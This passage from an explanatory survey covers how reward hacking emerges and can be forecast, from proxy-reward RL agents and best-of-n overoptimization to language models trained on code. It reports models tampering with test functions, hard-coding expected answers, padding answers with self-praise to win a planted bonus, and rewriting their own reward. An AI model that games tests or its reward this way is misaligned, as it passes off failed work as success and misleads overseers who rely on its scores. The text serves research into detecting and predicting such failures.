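They also marked the transitions on their charts by eye, without a statistical test to distinguish a step from a steep slope. This weakens the claim about how sharp the changes were, but not the finding that small networks merged and large ones stopped. Schaeffer and colleagues say that large models might still have some genuinely abrupt abilities, and that they are disputing a set of earlier claims.

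Later work has found jumps in performance that remain under continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared saved versions of language models by how well they predicted text. Performance on two sets of exam questions rose sharply once prediction error fell below a certain point. The turning point remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with continuous measures, including the probability the model gave to the right answer. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps and leave others. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI systems, it is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's mechanisms.

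### One run per size

The most serious objection is that the results may be due to luck. Training starts from random settings, determined by a number called the seed, and two runs that differ only in their seed can end with different policies. Pan and colleagues don't report how many seeds they used.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes the results split into two clusters, models that had learned to handle longer numbers and models that had not. The probability of landing in the successful cluster rose gradually with model size, but a chart that followed a single seed from size to size could show either a sudden leap or a steady improvement.

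The clusters remained under a continuous measure of error, so they weren't an artifact of the metric. Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a larger model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset its last layers and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. Only some of the runs learned to answer in the required format. All 80 runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter version did.

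Their grammar experiment is closest to a choice between strategies. The training examples fitted two different rules for turning a statement into a question, the correct English rule and a simpler one based on word order. Models with three layers applied neither rule consistently and mostly scored around 70%. Models with six layers were more consistent, but which rule they learned depended on the random seed. Most runs learned the correct rule and scored 100%, while some learned the wrong one and scored 0%.

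If reward hacking behaves this way, a gradual rise in its probability could look like a threshold. Suppose the chance that a run learns to stop on the ramp is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four network sizes. With one run per size, there is a 54% chance that the results switch exactly once, from merging to stopping, as size increases. A researcher would naturally report a phase transition at the size where the switch appears, and another researcher using new seeds might report it at a different size.

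The addition experiments also had a real threshold, at a smaller size than the single-run charts suggest. No model with fewer than three layers could handle the longer numbers. Some three-layer runs were highly successful, but most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. Researchers might therefore find a strategy in a small network by training it enough times. If 2% of small runs learned to stop on the ramp, about 150 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing it. If a large network took 100 times as much compute to train, those 150 runs would use as much as one and a half large ones. Repeated training would not help below the minimum size, where the probability of learning the strategy is zero.

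Later studies show that the hacking itself is repeatable. Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on the proxy with five seeds in each of the traffic, pandemic and insulin environments, and compared them with a base policy, an ordinary policy such as a model of human driving. All the true rewards are negative, so a larger number after the minus sign is worse:

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on proxy (median) | Spread across seeds (standard deviation) |
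|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | 3.53 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | 6.86 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | 1.6 |

In traffic and insulin, the losses are far too large and consistent to be explained by an unlucky seed. The pandemic runs vary more. But Laidlaw and colleagues were comparing ways to prevent reward hacking and didn't vary network size, so their results don't show whether the change with size is sudden. Work on language models doesn't settle the question either. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a size threshold for reward hacking on coding tasks, while *SpecBench* (2026) finds less reward hacking in stronger models.

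### What the small networks revealed

A designer who has only a small network can still check whether the proxy and the true reward move together. Pan and colleagues did this with agents that had completed less than 1% of their training. They ran each agent 30 times and calculated the correlation between the two rewards, which is 1 when they rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated. In most cases the correlation was strongly positive, yet the agents later hacked some of these proxies. In fully trained agents, the correlation was lower but still high.

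The exception was the highway proxy that replaced commute time with average speed, where the correlation was negative. Checking the correlation at the start of training would have exposed the fault in this proxy, although it is the best-known example of a hidden fault. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation between the same two quantities when they sampled individual moments of simulated human driving, so whether the check exposes the fault depends on whose driving researchers measure and how.

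A high correlation offers little protection because it describes only the behaviour in the sample. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so data from human driving contains almost nothing about what happens when a car does. Laidlaw and colleagues make this precise with a guarantee. If r is the correlation under the base policy, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × D)),

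where both gains are in standard deviations and D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy's situations and actions depart from those of the base policy. With r = 0.9 and D = 1, the proxy has to rise by only 0.44 standard deviations before the formula guarantees an improvement. With D = 100, it has to rise by 4.4. For a policy that does something the base policy never does, the formula guarantees nothing.

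This suggests looking for policies that behave unusually, even when nobody can measure the true reward. In a test by Pan and colleagues, a detector is given a trusted policy, from a small or medium-sized network with an acceptable true reward, and classifies another policy as acceptable or problematic. One of the researchers had labelled the policies by their true reward and left out the unclear cases. The three detectors measured how differently the two policies choose their actions. Two averaged the difference over a run, one using the Jensen–Shannon formula and the other the Hellinger formula, and the third used the range of the Hellinger distance.

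The researchers scored the detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

| Task | Average, Jensen–Shannon | Average, Hellinger | Range, Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, misweighting | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
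| Highway bottleneck, misweighting | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Highway merge, speed measured near merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway merge, speed for commute time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and the best one for the pandemic was the worst for three of the four highway tasks. A designer who didn't already know the kind of fault would have no way to choose between them. The scores are also imprecise. Even with 23 policies, the largest number in any task, a detector could score almost 75% by guessing at random.

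Comparing actions may be the wrong approach in some environments. In the insulin simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, so its actions look normal, but the small differences add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. Penalizing unusual situations as well as unusual actions during training worked much better, and in all three environments the agents ended with a higher true reward than the base policy. The designers needed a base policy they were content with, but they didn't need to know the hack in advance.

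## Sampling many answers and keeping the best: smooth curves and rare outputs

The faulty-reward experiments used optimization to change the agent. Best-of-n sampling is simpler and leaves the model unchanged. It samples n answers to the same question from a language model, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. The search budget is n. The scores usually come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

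Best-of-n is the purest case of wide search. Each draw is independent, so the result is always something the model could have written on its first try. Language models give almost all text some probability, but plenty of it is too unlikely to appear in practice. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used an optimization method to build token strings that a reward model would score highly. A chat model would produce the best of these strings about once in 10^582 tries.

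### How far selection moves a model

Suppose we rank every possible answer by score and express percentiles as fractions from 0 to 1. One draw lands below percentile u with probability u, so all n draws do with probability u^n. The chance of returning an answer from the top 0.1% therefore rises from 0.1% with one draw to 63% with 1,000. No single answer can become more than n times as likely as it was with one draw.

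The usual measure of the whole shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer that best-of-n returns, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average. At percentile u this ratio is n × u^(n−1), and the average works out as

log n − (n − 1)/n.

The log n term comes from the factor n, and the subtracted term accounts for the best draw usually falling slightly below the 100th percentile. Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For n = 1,000, the divergence is 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits. For n = 1,000,000, it is 12.8 nats, or 18.5 bits, so sampling a thousand times as many answers only about doubles the divergence.

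The formula requires independent draws, no tied scores and so many possible answers that the model is unlikely to write the same one twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is otherwise an upper limit. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely answers, so selection can at most return the better one every time, a shift of 0.69 nats (one bit) however large n becomes. They also show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. At n = 1,000, this bound guarantees an error below 0.1 nats only if no answer has a probability above about 1 in 20 million. Long essays easily meet that condition, unlike one-word answers.

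Under the same conditions, we can calculate how often best-of-n finds a new favourite, which is what the preference test counts. The kth answer beats all earlier ones with probability 1/k. Adding these probabilities gives an average of about 6.9 new favourites between the 1,000th answer and the millionth, or 2.3 for every tenfold increase in n. New favourites never stop appearing, but they become rarer. Their rate doesn't depend on the model, the question or the quality of the reward model.

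### The rise and fall of true quality

A higher score is useful only if the answer is better. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how scores diverge from quality as answers are selected for higher scores. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then selected answers by proxy score and checked them with the gold model. The answers came from versions of GPT-3, which are very weak by current standards.

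As n grew, the average gold score rose, levelled off and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, a simple curve fitted the results:

gold score = d × (α − β × d).

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly the proxy's faults reduce that rate. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, it is 0.90 at n = 10 and 1.18 at n = 100. It peaks at 1.25 near n = 1,400, is still 1.02 at n = 1 million, and would return to its starting level only at about n = 200 billion.

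For reinforcement learning against the same proxies, the best fit was d × (α − β × log d). Reinforcement learning took much more KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the answers, and also to make them worse. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores instead, the curves looked much more alike.

Gao and colleagues also chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment to n = 60,000, and the curve predicted the new results well. α and β changed smoothly as the proxy got larger, so the height of the peak was predictable too. A larger language model gained less from selection but reached its peak at almost the same divergence. But Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of language model, too few to detect the kind of jump that Pan and colleagues reported.

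These smooth curves are averages over many questions. For a single question, the selected answer changes abruptly each time a new sample scores higher than all the earlier ones. One of Gao and colleagues' examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
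| 3,000 to 10,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Someone with the curve could forecast the average score at n = 30,000, but not the pothole answer. The gold model also scores the pothole answer higher than the sponge answer, which few people would. The experiment measures only how far the proxy departs from the gold model, so it misses the gold model's own mistakes.

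Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They also warn that a system that can deliberately manipulate the proxy might cause abrupt changes that break the trend.

### How much the curve depends on data

Later work has confirmed that quality rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits training methods that have no separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging quality. A quadratic in d, the same form as the best-of-n curve, fit about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall.

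Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then used the proxies to select from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The peak gold score rose in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

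Their theory explains why. If true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a certain point, more selection is useless because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify better answers. Since K is about log n − 1, the useful number of answers grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. For the smallest proxies, though, plain log M fitted almost as well as its square root.

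### Light and heavy tails

The proxy's worst errors largely determine whether wider search degrades gradually or collapses. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus an error. The error has a light tail if the probability of extreme values falls very quickly, as in a normal distribution, and a heavy tail if it falls more slowly than exponentially, so that enormous errors are unusual but not negligible.

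Consider two proxies, with true quality following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The light-tailed proxy adds a normally distributed error of the same size to every answer. The heavy-tailed proxy scores 999 answers in 1,000 perfectly and overrates the other one by at least 10 points, whatever its quality. Half of these errors exceed 20 points, a tenth exceed 100 and a hundredth exceed 1,000. The table gives the average true quality of the selected answer:

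| n | Light-tailed proxy | Heavy-tailed proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.0 |

With the light-tailed proxy, an answer needs both high quality and a lucky error to get an extreme score, so more search keeps helping. With the heavy-tailed proxy, a huge error is enough, and by n = 10,000 the search almost always finds an overrated answer that is no better than a random one. Anyone who compared the proxies at n = 100 would have chosen the heavy-tailed one, and about 90% of the searches using it would have contained no overrated answer.

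Kwa and colleagues prove that this pattern is general when the error is independent of quality. As the score threshold for selecting answers rises, true quality grows without limit if the errors are light-tailed, but returns to the average if they are sufficiently heavy-tailed. Gao and colleagues show that true quality always rises with the proxy score when such an error is normally distributed, so the fall in their own curves must have another cause, such as errors that depend on quality.

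The simple rule about tails can fail when an answer's error depends on its quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses a case in which poor answers are more likely to have large errors. More selection then makes the result steadily worse, and the decline is faster when the error's tail is lighter.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a worst case around one answer that has a probability of about 3/n, where n is the number of samples. The samples include that answer about 95% of the time, and the loss grows at least in proportion to √n times the reward model's error. Knowing the average error isn't enough to rule out this case, because the loss also depends on which answers the reward model misjudges.

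Best-of-n has some built-in protection against rare, overrated answers. Suppose a language model writes a vastly overrated answer once in a billion tries. Reinforcement learning could raise that to once in a thousand while adding only 0.013 nats of KL divergence, so a KL penalty would hardly discourage it. Best-of-n would need about a million draws, or 12.8 nats, to do the same. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n avoids the severe form of this failure for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, though the class doesn't include tails as heavy as the one in the table.

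### What real reward models do

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two openly available reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model were close to normally distributed. This is reassuring about common errors, but a sample of that size would probably miss a fault that affects one answer in 100,000.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied mathematics and programming problems, where an answer is either correct or incorrect. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, the average score matters most when n is small and the spread matters most when n is large. When correct answers score higher on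 average but incorrect ones vary more, the incorrect ones catch up at roughly

n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2 × (σ_w − σ_c)²)).

The exponential makes this turning point extremely sensitive to the reward model. Going by Yano and colleagues' average figures for one language model on school mathematics, the turning point comes at about 22 answers with one reward model and about 280 with another.

The experiments tested six reward models on 2,878 problem and language model pairs, with 10,000 answers for each pair. In 71% of the cases in one analysis, correct answers had a higher average reward score, but the scores of incorrect answers were more spread out. The theory predicts that accuracy in these cases will eventually fall as more answers are sampled. Yet overall accuracy was still rising at the largest sample sizes. With one of the stronger reward models, it rose from 33.5% with 32 answers per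 problem to 39.5% with 8,192.

On the problems where reward hacking occurred, accuracy with the same reward model rose slightly from 15.7% at n = 32 to 16.2% at n = 256, then fell to 4.9% at n = 8,192. Some fall is inevitable because this group includes only problems where hacking occurred, but neither the overall average nor the results up to n = 256 gave any sign of one this large.

The turning point can be estimated from the scores alone, without knowing which answers are correct. Yano and colleagues fit two overlapping normal curves to the scores collected so far, treat the higher one as the correct answers, and stop sampling once n passes the estimated turning point. On the hacked problems, this raised accuracy at the largest budget from 4.9% to 8.6%, recovering only a small part of what had been lost. It also saved 28% of the computation overall.

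Other methods change the selection rule or use labelled answers. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses a set of answers of known quality to estimate when further selection will start to do harm. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalizes unusual answers. With this penalty, accuracy on school mathematics kept improving as n grew, whereas with ordinary best-of-n it rose and then fell. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge answers by how often they win a direct comparison. They prove that, by this measure, a modified best-of-n eliminates reward hacking.

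### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A model that serves many users also generates a huge number of answers, though nobody selects the best. A developer may test a few thousand queries before release, while users send billions, so behaviour too rare to appear in the tests can occur regularly after release.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict such behaviour before it appears. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model's answer will show the behaviour. One query whose answers all look harmless may have a probability of one in a million, and another may have one in ten thousand. A pass-or-fail test would miss these differences, which show how the highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows.

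The method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores should rise in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. On this line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor.

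For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the worst in 10,000 should have a probability of about 10^−2.7 (1 in 460), and the worst in 100,000 about 10^−1.8 (1 in 60). A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly have found nothing.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, mostly with requests for dangerous information. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close. Forecasts over this wider range were off by a factor of about 50 on average, with the largest errors mainly where the true probability was tiny. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor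 of about 250 on average and underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific wording, which can be read directly from the model. In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted any that contained the key information. The forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 on average, and in three quarters of cases they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would pass 50%. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, although a model's quiz answers may differ from what it does in practice.

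The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the tests. Forecasting from thousands of queries to billions would mean extending the line another three orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far. The method also assumes that users send the same kinds of queries as the testers. People who adapt their requests to get past a model's safeguards break that assumption.

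*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the same method to agents other than language models and adjusts their training so that forecasts from a small set of tasks also hold for a much larger set.

### Behaviour that nobody has named

Jones and colleagues need a test that labels each answer as showing the behaviour or not to calculate these probabilities. Their method can therefore predict how often a model will show that behaviour across a million queries, but it can't detect behaviours that nobody has thought to look for, such as box surfing in hide-and-seek.

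*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) separates estimating how likely a rare event is from exploring what rare events look like. Exploration can begin with ordinary conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Carroll, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes past conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details and has a new model write the next reply. Reviewers can then search the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and count the known ones. The estimated rates were informative about what happened after release.

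But a simulated conversation reveals only what the model does in it, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that the approach loses precision for very rare events. A behaviour that occurs once in a million replies will usually be missing from a simulation of 100,000 replies. If it does appear, it will probably be in only one reply, and a reviewer still has to notice it.

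## Language models trained on code: when reward hacking takes over, and whether small runs predict it

Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, so an answer the model writes once in 10,000 tries stays that rare however often it is selected. Reinforcement learning uses similar samples to change the model. Developers often train language models on tasks that a program can check, such as coding problems with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, the program runs the tests, and training makes the attempts that passed more likely. If an attempt passed by tampering with the tests, training makes tampering more likely too.

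A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. It calculates an attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

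Because of this comparison, a shortcut is reinforced more strongly on hard problems than on easy ones. Suppose a group has 16 attempts, and every attempt that passes earns the same reward. If one attempt passes by using the shortcut and the other 15 fail, its advantage is 3.9. If eight of the others solve the problem honestly and seven fail, its advantage is only 0.9. If all 16 pass, every advantage is zero. A shortcut that none of the attempts used is not reinforced, however much reward it would have earned.

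### A steady rise that looks sudden

Suppose a model cheats in 1 of every 10,000 attempts at first, and each training step raises the odds of cheating by 10%. Each step uses 256 attempts.

| Training step | Share of attempts that cheat | Average number in a batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.03 |
| 25 | 0.1% | 0.3 |
| 50 | 1.2% | 3 |
| 75 | 11% | 29 |
| 100 | 58% | 148 |
| 125 | 94% | 240 |

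The odds grow at the same pace throughout, but almost all the visible change comes after step 50. An observer who checked only occasional samples would probably miss the early growth, as with the behaviour in the first section that doubled with each success.

Real training is less regular at the start, because cheating can't become more common until the model has cheated once. With these numbers, the first cheat takes about 40 steps on average, but a tenth of runs produce it within about four steps and another tenth take 90 or more. Cheating could therefore start to grow more than 80 steps later in one run than in another with identical settings.

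### Discovery or amplification

Training can reinforce a shortcut only after the model has used it, so in a narrow sense training always amplifies existing behavior. It is harder to determine whether the starting model would ever have used the shortcut without training.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model rewrote its own reward, an extreme hack, before and after training on a series of milder ways to game a task. Beforehand, when the model had been trained only to be helpful, it never did this in 100,000 attempts, so its true rate was probably below 3 in 100,000. Afterwards, it did so 45 times in 32,768 attempts, or about once in 730. That is at least a 45-fold increase, although the training had never rewarded this hack. We can't tell from the initial zero whether the behaviour was absent or just very rare.

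Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, describe a clearer case of amplification. They trained models on programming problems where passing the printed examples was enough for full reward. At first, most solutions that passed only the examples were ordinary mistakes. Programs that stored the expected answers were much rarer, but they took over during training. A developer who ranked the faults by how common they were at the start would not have predicted which one took over.

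Researchers have a similar dispute about reasoning skills. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models from before and after reinforcement learning many attempts at the same problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved more of the problems. This can happen if a model becomes reliable at some solutions during training and loses others. An original model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256, while a trained model that has lost the method never will. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives how training could cause such losses by discouraging a correct strategy that is less general than its rivals.

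Studies of longer training report new abilities. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps, and it solved some problems that the original had failed in every attempt, though those failures don't prove that the original lacked the ability. Training length may explain part of the disagreement. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a model in training at first mostly samples tokens it has already explored, and reasoning ability emerges in a later stage, which a short run might not reach.

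### Why some shortcuts appear early and others late

In ordinary training it is hard to tell when reward hacking begins, because nobody knows the true quality of each answer. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) address this by deliberately adding a flaw to the reward. Their environment, CHERRL, covers open-ended tasks whose answers no program can check, so a language model scores each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has one particular feature, such as certain words, a fixed format, a blessing or praise for itself. Training uses the total, but the researchers also track the score without the bonus, which they call the clean reward.

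They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which two signals, after smoothing, have both passed set thresholds. The signals are the average gap between the total and the clean reward, and the share of high-scoring answers that contain the feature. Any single pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, so they try 12 pairs and use the most common onset step. They also give the range from earliest to latest.

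They ran the experiment with four features on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, always with a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, with onsets from step 68 to step 478. The instruction-following runs show the spread:

| Feature that earns the bonus | Onset | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
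|---|---|---|---|
| Certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The last column gives the odds ratio between the feature and good answers before any hacking began. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers, and a ratio below 1 means it was more common in poor ones. For example, if 10% of good answers and 17% of poor answers contained self-praise, the ratio would be about 0.54.

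Training for quality incidentally makes the feature more common when it tends to accompany good answers, so the model soon earns the bonus often enough to reinforce it. The bonus takes longer to have an effect when the feature tends to accompany poor answers, because training for quality then discourages it. The three health runs followed the same pattern, with ratios of 1.02, 0.91 and 0.57 and onsets at steps 68, 91 and 460, respectively.

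Across all six runs, those with higher ratios tended to begin hacking earlier. The rank correlation is about −0.83, which is suggestive but rests on very few points, and the run with the highest ratio began hacking later than two runs with lower ones. If the pattern holds more widely, developers could use the first 60 steps of a run to predict whether the model will start using a known shortcut early or late, with about an eighth of the training needed to reach step 478. They would still need to know which feature to count and have a trustworthy measure of good answers, both of which the researchers supplied in CHERRL.

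How fast a shortcut spreads after its onset seems to depend instead on how reliably the untrained model can produce it on request. In five of the six runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset. The exception was the fixed format on instruction-following. When Wang, Hao and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the specified words every time, the blessing in 98.7% of 300 trials, self-praise in 95% and the format in only 66%. The model could therefore already produce all of these features, and training mainly taught it when they would be rewarded.

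The hacking made the model worse at following instructions. On a separate test of this skill, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a planted fault, and 23.7 after training with the self-praise bonus.

No hacking appeared when the bonus rewarded blessings in instruction-following or a fixed format in health answers. The researchers suspect both features were too rare in those tasks for the model to find in the time available. The model might have found them in a longer run, so these two results don't show that the faults were harmless.

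### Forecasting the onset from smaller runs

CHERRL can give its early warning only after a run has started. Deng and colleagues ask whether a developer can predict the onset of reward hacking before then, using only smaller models. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. They recorded 325 runs and more than 19.3 million attempts, using about 9,000 GPU-hours.

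Each run had one of two loopholes. In 305 runs, the prompt told the model that a function called run_tests() would check its solution, but didn't show the function. The model could write its own version, and a solution that passed it received the same reward as a correct one. The other 20 runs had the loophole described earlier, in which passing the printed examples was enough. For a problem about colouring a grid, one answer that used this loophole returned stored results for three grid sizes and 0 for every other size.

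The researchers classified every attempt as correct, hacking or other. In the run_tests() environment, they counted an attempt as hacking if it tampered with the tests, even when the solution was correct. They defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacking. This is much later than CHERRL's onset, which marks when the shortcut starts to matter.

Their simulator, SimHack, contains no language model. For each problem it stores three probabilities, one for each category, and it simulates how training would change them. A simulated step draws attempts at random from the current probabilities, calculates their advantages as GRPO would, and updates every problem by the rule

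new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β.

The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The factor α strengthens or weakens a behaviour in proportion to how common it already is, and β adds to it directly. Both depend on which behaviours the step happened to draw. They also link the problems, so a hack that earns reward on one can make hacking more likely on all the others. In practice, SimHack applies the rule to the logarithm of the odds. Adding a fixed amount to this logarithm at every step multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, as in the table at the start of this section. SimHack also spreads each change over several steps.

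Deng and colleagues fitted the rule to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, choosing the values that made the recorded behaviour most likely. They then predicted the outcomes of eight training recipes for the 4-billion-parameter model. A recipe consists of the starting model, the order of the problems and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. SimHack simulated each recipe 100 times. Its only information about the larger model was its behaviour in 1,024 attempts at each problem before training.

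To check the predictions, the researchers trained the larger model ten times with each recipe. They treated five of these runs as the true outcome and used the other five as a competing forecast, then repeated the comparison with 100 random splits.

| Forecast based on | Error in the median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack, fitted to ten 0.6-billion-parameter runs | 11.3% | 0.85 |
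| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

A simulation of a larger model could beat real runs of that model, probably because onsets vary so much from run to run that the median of five is a rough estimate, while 100 simulated runs average out most of this variation. The onset treated as the truth is also the median of only five runs, so even a perfect forecast would show some error.

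Both forecasts had an error of exactly zero for the recipe with a lower learning rate, probably because hacking never reached half of the attempts. When a run ends before that point, the researchers record its final step as the onset, which makes the onset trivial to predict. Without this recipe, the average errors rise to 12.9% and 26.9%. SimHack still has the smaller error in six of the remaining seven recipes.

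A cautious developer would care more about how soon hacking might begin in an unlucky run than about the median. SimHack was barely better than the five real runs at predicting the step by which a fifth of runs have reached their onset, with an average penalty of 7.9% against 8.3%. The penalty is larger when the predicted step is too late than when it is too early. SimHack did worse than the real runs on three recipes.

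The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and a single run of the larger model takes about 49, so SimHack saves compute once a developer wants to compare more than a few recipes. This comparison excludes the initial sampling of 1,024 attempts at each of 992 problems. That is about a million attempts, roughly as many as 20 average runs of the larger model would generate at the default settings. The developer has to do this sampling only once for each starting model, and generating attempts takes less compute than training on them.

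The larger model also has less than seven times as many parameters as the smaller one, and both trained on the same problems with the same loopholes. Pan and colleagues found abrupt changes, such as the car that stopped on the highway ramp, when model size varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. SimHack hasn't been tested over a range that wide.

### Why the starting rate doesn't settle the onset

In Deng and colleagues' runs, how often a model hacked before training did not reliably predict how soon it would reach the onset. Some models with a higher starting rate took much longer to reach it than models that hardly hacked at all. The starting rate was informative in earlier work that Deng and colleagues cite.

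This is unsurprising if the odds of hacking grow by a constant percentage per step. If hacking starts at 1 in 10,000 attempts and its odds grow by 10% per step, it reaches half of attempts after about 97 steps. If it starts at 1 in 1,000 but its odds grow by only 5% per step, it takes about 142 steps. The number of steps depends on the logarithm of the starting rate, so a tenfold difference in that rate matters less here than halving the growth rate.

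How fast reward hacking grows depends on the training settings. A higher learning rate changes the model more at each step. More attempts per problem give rare hacks more chances to appear. If a hack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each attempt, it appears in about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts and 6.2% of groups of 64. In the experiments, larger groups could make hacking start earlier.

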